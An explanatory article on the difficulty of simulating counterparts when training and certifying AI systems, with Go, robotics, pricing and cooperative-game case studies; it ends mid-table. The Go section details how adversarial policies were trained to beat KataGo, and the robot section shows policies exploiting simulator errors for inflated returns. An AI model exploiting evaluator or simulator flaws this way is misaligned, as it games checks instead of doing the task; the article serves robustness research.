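# Why Other Agents Are Hard to Simulate When Training and Certifying AI Systems

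## What a simulator must supply, and why behaviour differs from physics

Many AI systems learn in a simulator, a computer program that calculates what would happen if the system took a given action. Simulators are cheap, fast and safe, because a simulated robot can fall a million times without damaging a real one. Developers and regulators also use them for testing, and some accept simulated results as part of the evidence for putting a system into service.

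A simulator has to reproduce the physics of the real setting and, if the setting includes people or other AI systems, their behaviour too. For example, a driverless car merges between drivers who may or may not make room, and a collision-avoidance system steers away from an aircraft whose pilot is also steering. A *counterpart* is any person or AI system, other than the one being trained or tested, whose actions affect the outcome. Counterparts are harder to simulate than objects, mainly because their behaviour can depend on the system they face.

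### Learning in a simulator

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) outlines the standard description. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. The expected return also depends on how the environment moves from state to state, so a change in the environment can change which policy is best.

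Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) define a simulator in *Position* as a software version of an environment in which actions have no real consequences. The developer can therefore run many copies at once, return the agent to any chosen state, or try one action repeatedly from the same state. None of this is possible with real people, because each person exists only once and remembers what has happened.

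Vandergrift and colleagues want researchers to separate two uses of simulators that papers often confuse. Some researchers treat the simulator as the task to be solved, as when a team looks for the strongest Go player or an engineer looks for the best controller for a model of a planned wastewater plant. Others use the simulator as a stand-in for the world, to find out how an algorithm would learn there while dealing with machines or people that the researcher does not control. An algorithm that learns from 1,024 parallel copies of a simulator may be excellent at solving it, but its results may be misleading about learning in the real world, which cannot be run in parallel copies. The paper sets aside a third use, sim-to-real, in which a developer trains a policy in a detailed simulator of a real task and then applies it to that task.

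A high score is the goal for someone who only wants to solve a simulator, but someone who means to deploy the policy uses the score to forecast how it will perform in the real setting. The difference between a policy's performance in the simulator and in the real setting is the *sim-to-real gap*. A *credible simulator* is one for which there is evidence that its predictions hold for the policies that people will train or judge in it. The requirement that the predictions hold for those policies matters most once counterparts are involved.

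### Where counterparts enter

With several agents present, the next state depends on what all of them do. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual formal set-up, a Markov game. Its transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, based on the current state and the actions of all agents together (the joint action).

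Take a single counterpart. Write s for the state, a for the agent's action, b for the counterpart's action and s′ for the next state. The physical rule is P(s′ | s, a, b). The counterpart has a policy of its own, q(b | s), which gives the probability of each action b in state s. The agent does not control b, so from its side the world follows

T(s′ | s, a) = Σ q(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b), with the sum running over all actions b.

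T is the physical rule averaged over what the counterpart might do. An engineer can know P exactly and still get T wrong because q is wrong. T also changes whenever q changes, even though the laws of physics stay the same. If the counterpart behaves differently when it faces a different policy, then q depends on the agent's policy, and so does T. The simulator then has to copy a separate environment for each policy that somebody might try in it. This is called *policy dependence*, and it means that a simulator checked with one policy may be wrong for another.

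Developers fill in q in several ways. *Log replay* repeats the counterparts' recorded actions, whatever the tested system does. A *reactive agent* is a simulated counterpart that responds to the tested system. Where recordings are missing or unwanted, developers can use *self-play*, training the system against or alongside current or past copies of itself.

In game theory, a *best response* is the policy that scores highest against a fixed set of counterpart policies. Reinforcement learning searches for a best response when the simulator holds the counterparts fixed. An *equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing only its own. Farhat and colleagues point out that finding an equilibrium can be computationally hard even when all the payoffs are known.

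The behaviour of other agents differs from friction or gravity in five respects. Other agents respond to the policy under test. They may model the agent being tested and hide their intentions from it. They keep learning after deployment. Data cover their behaviour only near policies already tried. Several equilibria may fit the same rules and rewards.

### A rival who responds

Two shops sell the same product. Each pays 5 per unit and charges 10. Customers go to the cheaper shop and split evenly when the prices are equal. With 100 customers a day, each shop serves 50, makes 5 on each, and earns 250.

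One shop considers cutting its price to 9 and builds a simulator from its records, in which the rival has charged 10 every day. In this replay simulator the rival stays at 10, so the shop takes all 100 customers at a margin of 4 and earns 400. The actual rival matches the cut, so the customers split again and the shop earns 200. The simulator therefore predicts that the cut will raise profit by 150, when it actually lowers profit by 50.

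This simulator would pass any test against the records, because it correctly puts the rival at 10 on every recorded day and also models customers and margins correctly. The error appears only when the shop does what it built the simulator to evaluate.

A reactive rival that matches any price cut would have given the correct 200. But this fixes only part of the problem, because the rival's rule can change as well as its price. A rival who learns that the shop now reprices every hour by algorithm may start undercutting instead of matching, or buy the same software. In principle, if the state included everything the rival knows and believes about the shop, the rival's rule might be fixed again, and there would be a single environment to copy. But nobody records those beliefs, and the enlarged environment includes many states that have never occurred.

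Economists have argued about this since 1976, when Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticised the statistical models of national economies that governments used to compare economic policies, such as taxes, spending and money growth. These models calculate the next state of the economy from its current state, the policy variables, random shocks and a fixed set of parameters θ. Economists estimated θ from past data and then simulated the economy under other policies. But θ summarises the decisions of people and firms, such as how much to spend or invest, and those decisions depend on their expectations, including what they expect the government to do. θ therefore changes when the policy changes. Lucas concluded that such simulations give "no useful information as to the actual consequences" of alternative policies.

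Lucas compared the true structure of the economy before a policy change with the true structure after it, so even a perfectly estimated model would fail in the same way. He granted that the models forecast well in the short run, but denied that this was any evidence for their use on new policies. The pricing simulator likewise gives the wrong answer despite its perfect record.

Lucas's example of an investment tax credit gives an idea of the size of the effect. A firm that expects the credit to last has no reason to hurry, while a firm that expects it to vanish next year buys equipment now. Assuming a 14% cost of capital and 15% annual depreciation, Lucas estimated that a frequent but short-lived credit would have roughly seven times the effect of a permanent one. The ratio was about 4.5 for a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one. The credit and the firms were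 the same in each case, and only the firms' expectations differed. These were rough calculations, and the ratios depend on how quickly firms adjust.

Lucas proposed treating θ as a function of the policy rule and estimating that function. He thought this feasible only for rules that the public knows and understands, since outsiders cannot predict how people will respond to a rule they have yet to work out. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* also made behaviour depend on policy. It kept two existing models of the American economy and simulated different rates of money growth, assuming that individuals form their expectations rationally. The simulated public then responds to the new policy, but its response depends on that assumption about how people think. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* includes the example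 of a central bank that learns an interest-rate rule by reinforcement learning in a simulated economy. That simulation would need a similar way to model the public's response to the rule.

The logic alone does not settle how much θ shifts in a given case. Keynesian economists later disputed whether such shifts explained the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. A frozen price is a good model of the rival shopkeeper if he never looks across the street, but someone has to find out whether he does.

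### What the records leave out, and what an error costs

Suppose every driver in a set of motorway recordings waited for a large gap before merging. The recordings would not show how other drivers react when a car pushes into a small gap. Physical data are incomplete too, but a physicist can often fill in what is missing, because the same equations hold at speeds nobody has recorded. No comparable equation describes how a driver reacts to being cut off.

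A standard result shows how much such holes can matter. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the task lasts H steps, and the simulator and the world start in the same state. The simulator's error is the total variation distance, meaning the largest difference between the simulator's and the world's probabilities for any event at the next step. Suppose also that this error is at most e in every state the new policy visits.

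Now run the policy in both at once, with the random draws arranged so that the two runs agree as often as possible. As long as both are in the same state, they part company at the next step with probability at most e. By step t there have been t − 1 transitions, so the chance that they have parted is at most (t − 1)e. A single reward can differ by at most 1, so the expected rewards at step t differ by at most (t − 1)e as well. Adding up the steps gives

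0 + e + 2e + … + (H − 1)e = eH(H − 1)/2.

For e = 0.01 and H = 100, the bound is 49.5, while the highest possible return is 100. An error of one percentage point per step therefore makes the guarantee nearly useless. For small errors, the bound grows with the square of the horizon.

The bound is somewhat too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof keeps adding errors for real and simulated runs that have already diverged. They instead track the probability that the runs still match, which is at least (1 − e) to the power t after t steps. With the same numbers, this gives about 36.6 instead of 49.5. No general bound can be tighter, because a simple case reaches this one. Suppose the real world stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, while the simulator has a 1% chance at each step of moving to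 a state with no reward, where it remains. The real return is 100 and the simulated return is about 63.4. Most simulators will do better than this worst case, since errors can cancel. However, if a developer deploys the policy with the best simulated return, its real return can fall short of the best policy's by up to twice the bound, because the simulator may overestimate the deployed policy and underestimate the best one.

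Errors in modelling a counterpart's behaviour contribute to e. If the simulated physics is exact, e is at most the distance between the counterpart's real and simulated action probabilities. A driver model that assigns one percentage point of probability to the wrong actions at each step can therefore account for the entire error of 0.01.

The error has to be small on the new policy's states because the argument uses only those states. The result in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) accordingly averages the error over the states and actions that the evaluated policy produces in the simulator. For the shop, the error on recorded days is 0. On the day of the cut, the simulator gives probability 1 to the rival charging 10, but the real rival charges 9. The error that day is therefore 1, the largest possible value, and no average over the records would reveal it.

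Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) quantify this mismatch in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. Their coverage constant is the largest factor by which any policy of interest visits a situation more often than the data do, and their guarantee multiplies the error on the data by that factor. If the data miss the new policy's states altogether, the guarantee provides no bound. Training can make the problem worse because it optimises for high simulated return, which errors in the policy's favour can raise. They write that a model that is 99% accurate on average can still fail on a single transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

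One proposed method trains the simulator through a contest between two players. One searches for the policy on which the simulator and the world disagree most, and the other corrects the simulator there. In experiments on small control tasks, this cut the error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The method needs fresh real-world samples from exactly the states that an exploitative policy would reach. Collecting them is inconvenient with a robot arm on a bench, but with people it means trying the exploitative policy on them, and they may behave differently the next time they meet it. For driving simulators, researchers have proved that validation with one driving policy may not carry over to another.

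### Several equilibria, hidden intentions, further learning

Even complete knowledge of the rules and of everyone's interests may not be enough to predict behaviour. Suppose the two shops set whole-number prices once, at the same time. If both charge 7, each earns 100. A shop that cut its price to 6 would serve 100 customers at a margin of 1 and still earn 100. Neither shop gains by changing its price, so this is an equilibrium. Both charging 6 and earning 50 each is another, as is both charging 5 and earning nothing. Both charging 8 is not an equilibrium, because a shop could raise its profit from 150 to 200 by cutting its price to 7.

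The actual shops charge 10, which is none of these. They keep that price because they compete every day and each expects the other to match a cut. In self-play on the one-off game, copies that start at 10 would undercut each other until they settled at 7 or 6. That result solves the game as written but predicts this rival poorly. When partners want to cooperate, convention often determines which equilibrium they choose, such as which side of the road to drive on. By contrast, a thrown ball's starting state and the forces on it determine where it lands.

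Counterparts can also mislead deliberately, which physical processes such as wind cannot do, even when they are hard to forecast. A poker player with a weak hand may bet as though it were strong because opponents use the bets to judge the hand. A simulator fitted to past bets reproduces how the player bet against past opponents, and the player can exploit anyone who relies on that pattern.

Agents can also change their behaviour in response to a system after its release. Spammers try new wordings until one gets past the filter, so a simulated spammer that was accurate on the day of release soon becomes outdated. Machines also change as tyres wear and motors weaken, but this wear does not adapt to defeat the braking system, and an engineer can measure it and plan for it. When several agents adapt at once, their changes can amplify each other. Farhat and colleagues describe a small disturbance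 that alters one agent's behaviour, which changes the environment of the others, whose adjustments then affect the first. They say that interaction magnifies the sim-to-real gap exponentially, but they offer this as a motivation for their work and do not measure it.

### Unknown friction and unknown intentions

Engineers handle physical uncertainty well with *domain randomisation*, which means training the policy over many values of the parameters they are unsure of. For example, each simulated episode gets a new floor friction from a range wide enough to include the real one. A walking policy that works at every friction in the range will probably work on the real floor, even if nobody has measured that floor's friction.

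This suits friction because friction is a number with known limits and doesn't depend on which walking policy is used. Intentions have neither property. Suppose the shop doesn't know what its rival will charge, so it draws the rival's price at random from 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 and averages the results.

| Shop's own price | Profit, rival frozen at 10 | Average profit, rival's price drawn from 8 to 12 | Profit, rival matches any cut |
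|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 300 | 270 | 150 |
| 9 | 400 | 280 | 200 |
| 10 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 11 | 0 | 180 | 0 |

The randomised simulator's estimate is less certain than log replay's, but it still favours the cut to 9. It varies the rival's price, but the uncertainty that matters is about the rival's rule for setting that price. The shop could instead randomise over rules: a rival who matches the cut, one who ignores it, and one who goes lower. This is better, but it works only to the extent that the collection includes a rule close to the actual rival's, and there is no obvious way to tell how wide the collection must be. A counterpart that learns can also observe the deployed policy and pick the response that hurts that policy most, however rare that response was in training.

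A stricter approach trains for the worst case over a chosen set of environments instead of the average. Farhat and colleagues take this approach, and state that the guarantee holds if the true environment lies in the set. Their set covers how the environment might respond to a given joint action. The equilibrium calculation produces the agents' policies, so uncertainty about what the other agents want would have to be represented in some other way. They also construct a game whose worst case leads into states that the training environment never produces, and prove that no algorithm can efficiently learn a robust equilibrium in that game through interaction alone.

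### Policies exploit physical simulators too

Physics can be hard to simulate too. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined a published simulator of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, with no other agents in it. The simulator is a neural network that predicts the robot's next state, then feeds each prediction back in to predict the one after. Singh trained policies inside 33 versions and variants of the simulator and tested them in a separate physics model of the robot.

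Singh rebuilt three of the simulators, training them on the recordings that the original developers had released. Policies trained in them earned simulated returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, against 2.07 for a policy trained in the developers' simulator. In the physics model, these three policies fell in every episode, while the one from the developers' simulator fell in 10%. The recordings explain much of this, because they contain 10,000 rows of walking and no falls. The network had no example of failure to learn from, and at most 0.2% of episodes in the rebuilt simulators ended in a fall. The failed policies had also strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as the developers' own policy does, into a region where the simulators' errors raised their returns.

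Making a simulator more accurate did not reliably produce better policies. Singh took the developers' simulator, which had produced policies that could walk, and trained it further on data from the test physics. All 18 copies he tested predicted that physics better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed. At the original learning rate, twenty training updates were enough to cause this failure. Singh says he does not know why. The possible causes he lists include the search for states that the simulator overrates, the absence of falls from the recordings, and an uncertainty penalty whose scale differs between simulators. The best check he found was to run a trusted policy inside the simulator and see how well it still walked, although this may only measure how far a copy has moved from the original.

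The evidence is thin in places. Singh worked alone on one robot with one gait, used a physics model he built himself and no hardware, and his main pre-registered comparisons of which checks predict good policies were inconclusive. Still, the failures are clear enough to show that a policy can exploit simulator errors without another agent being involved. Broader data did not fix the failures either. Simulators trained from scratch on 6 million steps of simulated motion produced no walking policy, partly because of design mistakes that Singh acknowledges. He can correct those mistakes and record more falls, and the physics of the floor will not change when a new policy walks on it.

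## Go: a superhuman program beaten by opponents it never met in training

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Both players see the whole board, and one player's win is the other's loss. The rules are exact and there is no physics to model, so in the notation above, the developer knows P perfectly and lacks only q, the opponent's policy. If simulated opponents can stand in for real ones in any setting, they should be able to do so in Go.

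### Why self-play should be enough

A game is zero-sum when whatever one side gains, the other loses. In a two-player zero-sum game, a developer doesn't need q. Suppose two policies form an equilibrium in which the first player's expected result is v. The second player cannot gain by switching to another policy, so no switch can lower the first player's expected result. The first player's equilibrium policy therefore guarantees an expected result of at least v against every possible opponent.

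In the experiments below, White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second, which rules out draws. In theory, the player of one colour can therefore always force a win, although nobody knows how. A player who followed an equilibrium policy and played each colour equally often would win at least half the games against any opponent.

The guarantee does not ensure the best result against every opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each option at random a third of the time. This breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock, although paper would win every round. The argument also applies only to games between two players with opposed interests. Drivers choosing a side of the road both want to avoid a collision, but they can still collide if each follows a policy from a different equilibrium.

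*Exploitability* measures how far a policy falls short of the guarantee. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the average amount a player could gain by switching to a best response while all other players keep their policies fixed. It is zero only at an equilibrium. For a Go program that plays both colours equally often, exploitability equals the best opponent's win rate minus one half, so it lies between 0 and 0.5.

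Idealised forms of self-play provably reach an equilibrium, but practical training can miss it. For example, a rock-paper-scissors agent that always learns to beat its latest copy moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, without getting any harder to beat. *GARIP* (2026) compared plain self-play with a method that keeps each new policy close to a running average of earlier ones. The averaging method produced agents that were harder to exploit in Connect Four and Othello, where plain self-play cycles, but it did not help in a small piece-dropping game without cycles.

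Self-play can also miss situations the program needs to learn from. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) found that standard self-play stalled far from equilibrium in a version of the card game Goofspiel where exploration was difficult, and that starting games from more varied positions helped. Go has about 10 to the power 172 possible states, so training can visit only a tiny fraction of them.

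*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed that a Go program able to beat professionals can still lose to opponents whom professionals beat. Some researchers had expected such cycles to fade at high levels of skill.

### An opponent trained against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, which learned by self-play. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo can also search through possible continuations before it moves, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches. The researchers estimate that the 2022 network plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with more than 128 visits per move.

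The researchers froze a copy of KataGo and trained a new network in games against it, in effect searching for a best response to one fixed opponent. The new network learned only from its own moves, because it was meant to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When planning ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, without using that network's internal weights. Because it would have learned little from losing constantly, it first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally the 2022 network with increasing amounts of search.

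A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass when KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. In a sample of these games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99.5% after its final move, but it won 1.2% of them.

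Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The first attacker lost every game against the patched program, so they trained a second attacker against it. This one also beat the original network without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
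| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The attacker used only 600 visits. The last two figures come from 50 games each and could be off by more than ten points, but the decline with more search is clear. Search is a slow remedy, though, because ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. At 4,096 visits, KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5.

The second attacker wins by capturing a ring of stones. In Go, a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker places a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it, forming a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could easily save the ring, for instance by capturing the small group inside, but it typically rates its chance of winning above 99% until just before the ring is captured. David Wu, KataGo's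 developer, suggested that programs like his misjudge groups that loop round and connect to themselves. Such groups are very rare in normal games.

The attacker is a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level on a public server after more than 2,300 games. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the attacker, so the rock-paper-scissors pattern occurs even with a program that plays at the highest level.

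People can use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, needed only the attacker's game records to learn the attack, not endless practice against a frozen copy of the bot. He then won 14 of 15 games without computer help against the strongest bot available on the same server, a KataGo version run by someone outside the team. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a lead with which a professional would beat practically anyone. The attacking program, without further training, also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

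Singh's walking robots failed partly because the recordings contained no falls. KataGo had an exact simulator and could generate any number of games, but those games rarely contained a ring of stones under attack.

### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences, training new attackers against each.

Wu had introduced the first defense in December 2022, when KataGo began playing 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made ring positions. That share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of its games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues won more often against two later networks. They also found a new attack without a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones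 and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

For the second defence, the team spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to withstand it. With a little search, the final program reliably beat all the earlier attackers. It remained vulnerable to the ninth attacker, which the team trained specifically against it, and to others trained outside the sequence.

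The third defence changed the type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might explain the trouble with large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

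| Defence | New attacker | Attacker's win rate (defender's visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added, December 2023 network | Two-stone gift | 91% (512) |
| Ring positions added, December 2023 network | Ring | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) |
| Ring positions added, May 2024 network | Ring | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth attacker, ring | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) |
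| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained, ring | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% (65,536) |

The defences made attacks harder, and several attackers did much worse once the defender searched more. But the attackers that beat the KataGo-based programs needed only 5% to 26% of the compute used to train the defender. The rings differed in size, position and the small group inside, but a human would find them all about equally easy to handle. The defended networks learned to handle the rings they had met, but not the general idea. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tried a mixture of the two network types. Tseng and colleagues describe the mixture as more robust but still vulnerable.

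Since convolutional networks are not the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself faces opponents with the same strength and blind spots, so no opponent exploits those blind spots during training. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and they leave open the possibility that deep learning in general is responsible.

### League training

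Developers can train a program against a wider set of opponents than copies of itself. The best-known attempt is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which Vinyals and colleagues described in 2019. They trained a *league* of agents. The main agents learned to do well against the league as a whole, including earlier versions of themselves. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses, and some played only against the main agents. An exploiter can be a poor player in general, like the ring attacker. But once it finds a weakness, the main agents keep facing that weakness in training and can learn to correct it.

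AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top rank for human players, which showed that a league can produce a very strong player in a game with hidden information and many competing strategies. But a ranking summarises results against the people who happened to play, so it doesn't measure how the finished agent would do against a new opponent trained only to beat it. KataGo would also do very well in a ranking of this kind.

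*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze each policy trained on a two-player fighting game, then trained a fresh exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. Policies trained with two-player methods, including league training, were mostly harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode. In separate tests, however, people still beat the trained models fairly consistently with simple tactics such as staying on the defensive and timing low kicks well.

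Wang and colleagues list leagues among the methods that may be more robust than self-play, though they require more compute. Neither Go team trained one, although the nine-round defence resembles a tiny league with one main agent and one exploiter at a time. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. A league big enough to cover every kind of ring might work, but most of its compute would go to the exploiters.

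### How much a rare weakness matters

There is good evidence that the weakness does not affect ordinary games. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favour. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes him as saying beforehand that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". He lost the first game and won the next two, but The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes him as unsure that he could do it consistently. Pelrine had given a KataGo bot nine stones and won. Shin is a far stronger player, but he needed two stones because he was playing normal Go rather than exploiting the weakness.

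Both results are sound because they measure different things. Average strength is the win rate across all opponents, weighted by how often each one turns up. Worst-case strength is the win rate against the opponent that beats the program most often, however rare that opponent is. Suppose KataGo wins 99.9% of normal games and 3% of games against the ring attack. If opponents use the attack in one game in 10,000, KataGo still wins 99.89% overall. If they use it in half of all games, KataGo wins about 51%.

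That mix of opponents changes over time. After Wang and colleagues published the attack, other players used it against several more programs. In *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the former champion Ke Jie claims that people can now beat top programs by playing senseless-looking moves, even after giving the programs nine stones. His claim, made on a livestream, is weak evidence about any particular program, and the newest network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. But it does suggest that the idea has spread among strong players.

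Average strength usually matters most in a training partner or an analysis tool. Someone certifying a system often needs to know its worst case, because a single failure may be unacceptable or because somebody may profit from causing one. More ordinary testing is a poor way to find that worst case. KataGo's training included about 57 million self-play games, which did not remove the weakness, while the attacker learned to exploit it in about one million games of training directed at doing so.

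Nobody can calculate the true worst case in a game as large as Go, so Tseng and colleagues propose standards that testers can apply. Under one, a program fails if a person of ordinary skill could take over at some point and reliably avoid the loss. All the defended programs fail, since amateurs can parry these attacks almost every time. Another standard measures how much compute it takes to train an attacker that wins. Testers can only put an upper limit on that amount, because an undiscovered attack may need less. A failed attack can also mislead testers. One separately trained attacker won just 4% of games against the nine-round defence at 4,096 visits, and a tester who had stopped there would have missed the attacker that won 59%.

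## Cooperative games: partners who were never human

The guarantee that an equilibrium policy gives in Go does not extend to games in which the players share one score. Each player does well only if the other's actions fit with its own, so the developer needs q, the partner's policy, even when the rules are simple and fully known.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small decision trees to show how competitive and cooperative games differ. In the competitive tree, the agent assumes a perfect opponent and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative tree, the agent assumes a perfect partner and aims for 8 points, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result available. Partners can also fail when neither makes a mistake.

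### Two levers

Suppose two partners who cannot talk each pull one of two levers. Both score 1 if they pull the same lever and 0 otherwise. In self-play, the agent pulls the left lever with probability p and so does its copy, so their expected score is p² + (1 − p)². This is lowest, at 1/2, when p is 1/2. Any small drift to one side makes that side pay better, and training then pushes p all the way to 0 or 1. The direction depends on the seed, the number that sets a training run's random choices. Say that run 1 settles on the left lever and run 2 on the right:

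| | With run 1's agent | With run 2's agent | With someone who pulls at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1's agent | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Run 2's agent | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Each run has found an equilibrium with the highest possible score, so a developer who looks at only one run sees nothing wrong. "Always left" and "always right" are *conventions*, equally good ways of coordinating that work only if all parties use the same one. *Cross-play* means testing agents with partners from other training runs. Here both agents score 1 in self-play and 0 in cross-play.

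Longer training does not help, because once both copies pull the same lever, neither gains by trying the other. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho et al., 2025) contrasts this with zero-sum games, where each side keeps looking for the other's weaknesses and so keeps meeting new situations.

### A kitchen for two

Carroll and colleagues built their test from the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. The test uses five kitchen layouts that pose different problems. In one, the cooks easily block each other. In another, the kitchen is a ring, and both cooks must walk around it in the same direction. In a third, they stand in separate rooms, and one has to pass everything to the other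 over a counter.

To model human partners, the researchers recorded people playing with each other online and kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen. They then trained two neural networks, each on a separate half of the games, to predict a player's next action from the state of the kitchen, a method called behaviour cloning. The first model served as a training partner, and the second stood in for a real person in tests.

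Self-play agents scored very well with their own copies and far worse with the stand-in. They struggled to match even the score the cloned model got when it played the agent's part. Agents trained together in a population of three did no better. An agent trained with the first human model did much better with the stand-in, though not as well as one trained with the stand-in directly, because the first model was slightly wrong. Such errors can lower scores a lot. A planning program that chose its moves using the first model got stuck in loops with the stand-in and scored far below the same planner when it knew the stand-in's policy.

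In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one. It waited for its partner to serve that soup while the partner filled the other pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it moved as if everyone would walk in its direction, and it kept colliding with its partner until the partner gave way.

The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two, a smaller advantage than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents, such as by stepping out of the way of one that always took the same route. The cloned model never learns, so simulation had made the self-play agents look worse than they were with people.

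The study also ran into policy dependence. The human model was built from games between people, but the participants knew they were playing with an AI. Many of them stopped cooking and got in the agent's way, apparently to see what would break it. Cooperative games between people would hardly prepare a model for that. The researchers dropped 41 games before the main analysis, in which the human-trained agent had a significant lead over self-play (p = 0.01). With the dropped games included, the lead just missed significance (p = 0.06).

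Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. The cloned model acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it may expose the agent to more situations, whether or not the model resembles a person. They thought this unlikely but proposed testing it by training one agent on arbitrary kitchens. Other researchers later ran that test.

### Hanabi and Other-Play

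Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tried to prevent arbitrary conventions from forming and used no human data. *Zero-shot coordination* means cooperating with a new partner without practicing together first.

In one coordination game, two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9, so self-play always settles on one of the nine. Two strangers trained separately this way have a one in nine chance of matching, which gives them an expected score of about 0.11. If both instead reason that the tenth lever is the only one that stands out, they both choose it and score 0.9.

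Other-Play applies this reasoning in training by using the game's symmetries, which are relabellings that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the tenth is not. Let J(π, π′) be the expected score when policies π and π′ play together. Self-play maximises J(π, π). Other-Play maximises the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all symmetries φ, so the agent trains with copies of itself that play under randomly chosen relabellings.

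Other-Play can find a distinguishing feature only if the game has one, so it cannot help when there are just two equal levers. If a player picks the first lever with probability p, then half the time the copy keeps its labels and the pair's expected score is p² + (1 − p)². The other half of the time the copy swaps its labels and the expected score is 2p(1 − p). The average is 1/2 for every p.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own hands. The cards have five colours and five ranks, and the players build a stack of each colour in rank order, for at most 25 points. They can give a limited number of hints, each pointing out all the cards of one colour or rank in a partner's hand. Three wrong plays end the game. Agents trained by playing with copies of themselves turn these hints into private codes. In one pairing of agents from different training runs, one hinted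 a colour to mean "discard your first card", and the other took it to mean "play your second".

The colours are interchangeable, which gives 120 symmetries, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains. Other-Play shuffles the colours separately for each player in every training game. A code that depends on red being red then fails in training, while the plain meaning of a hint, that these cards share a colour, survives. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods. Two of the methods included an extra exercise in which the agent predicts whether its own cards are playable:

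| Training | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
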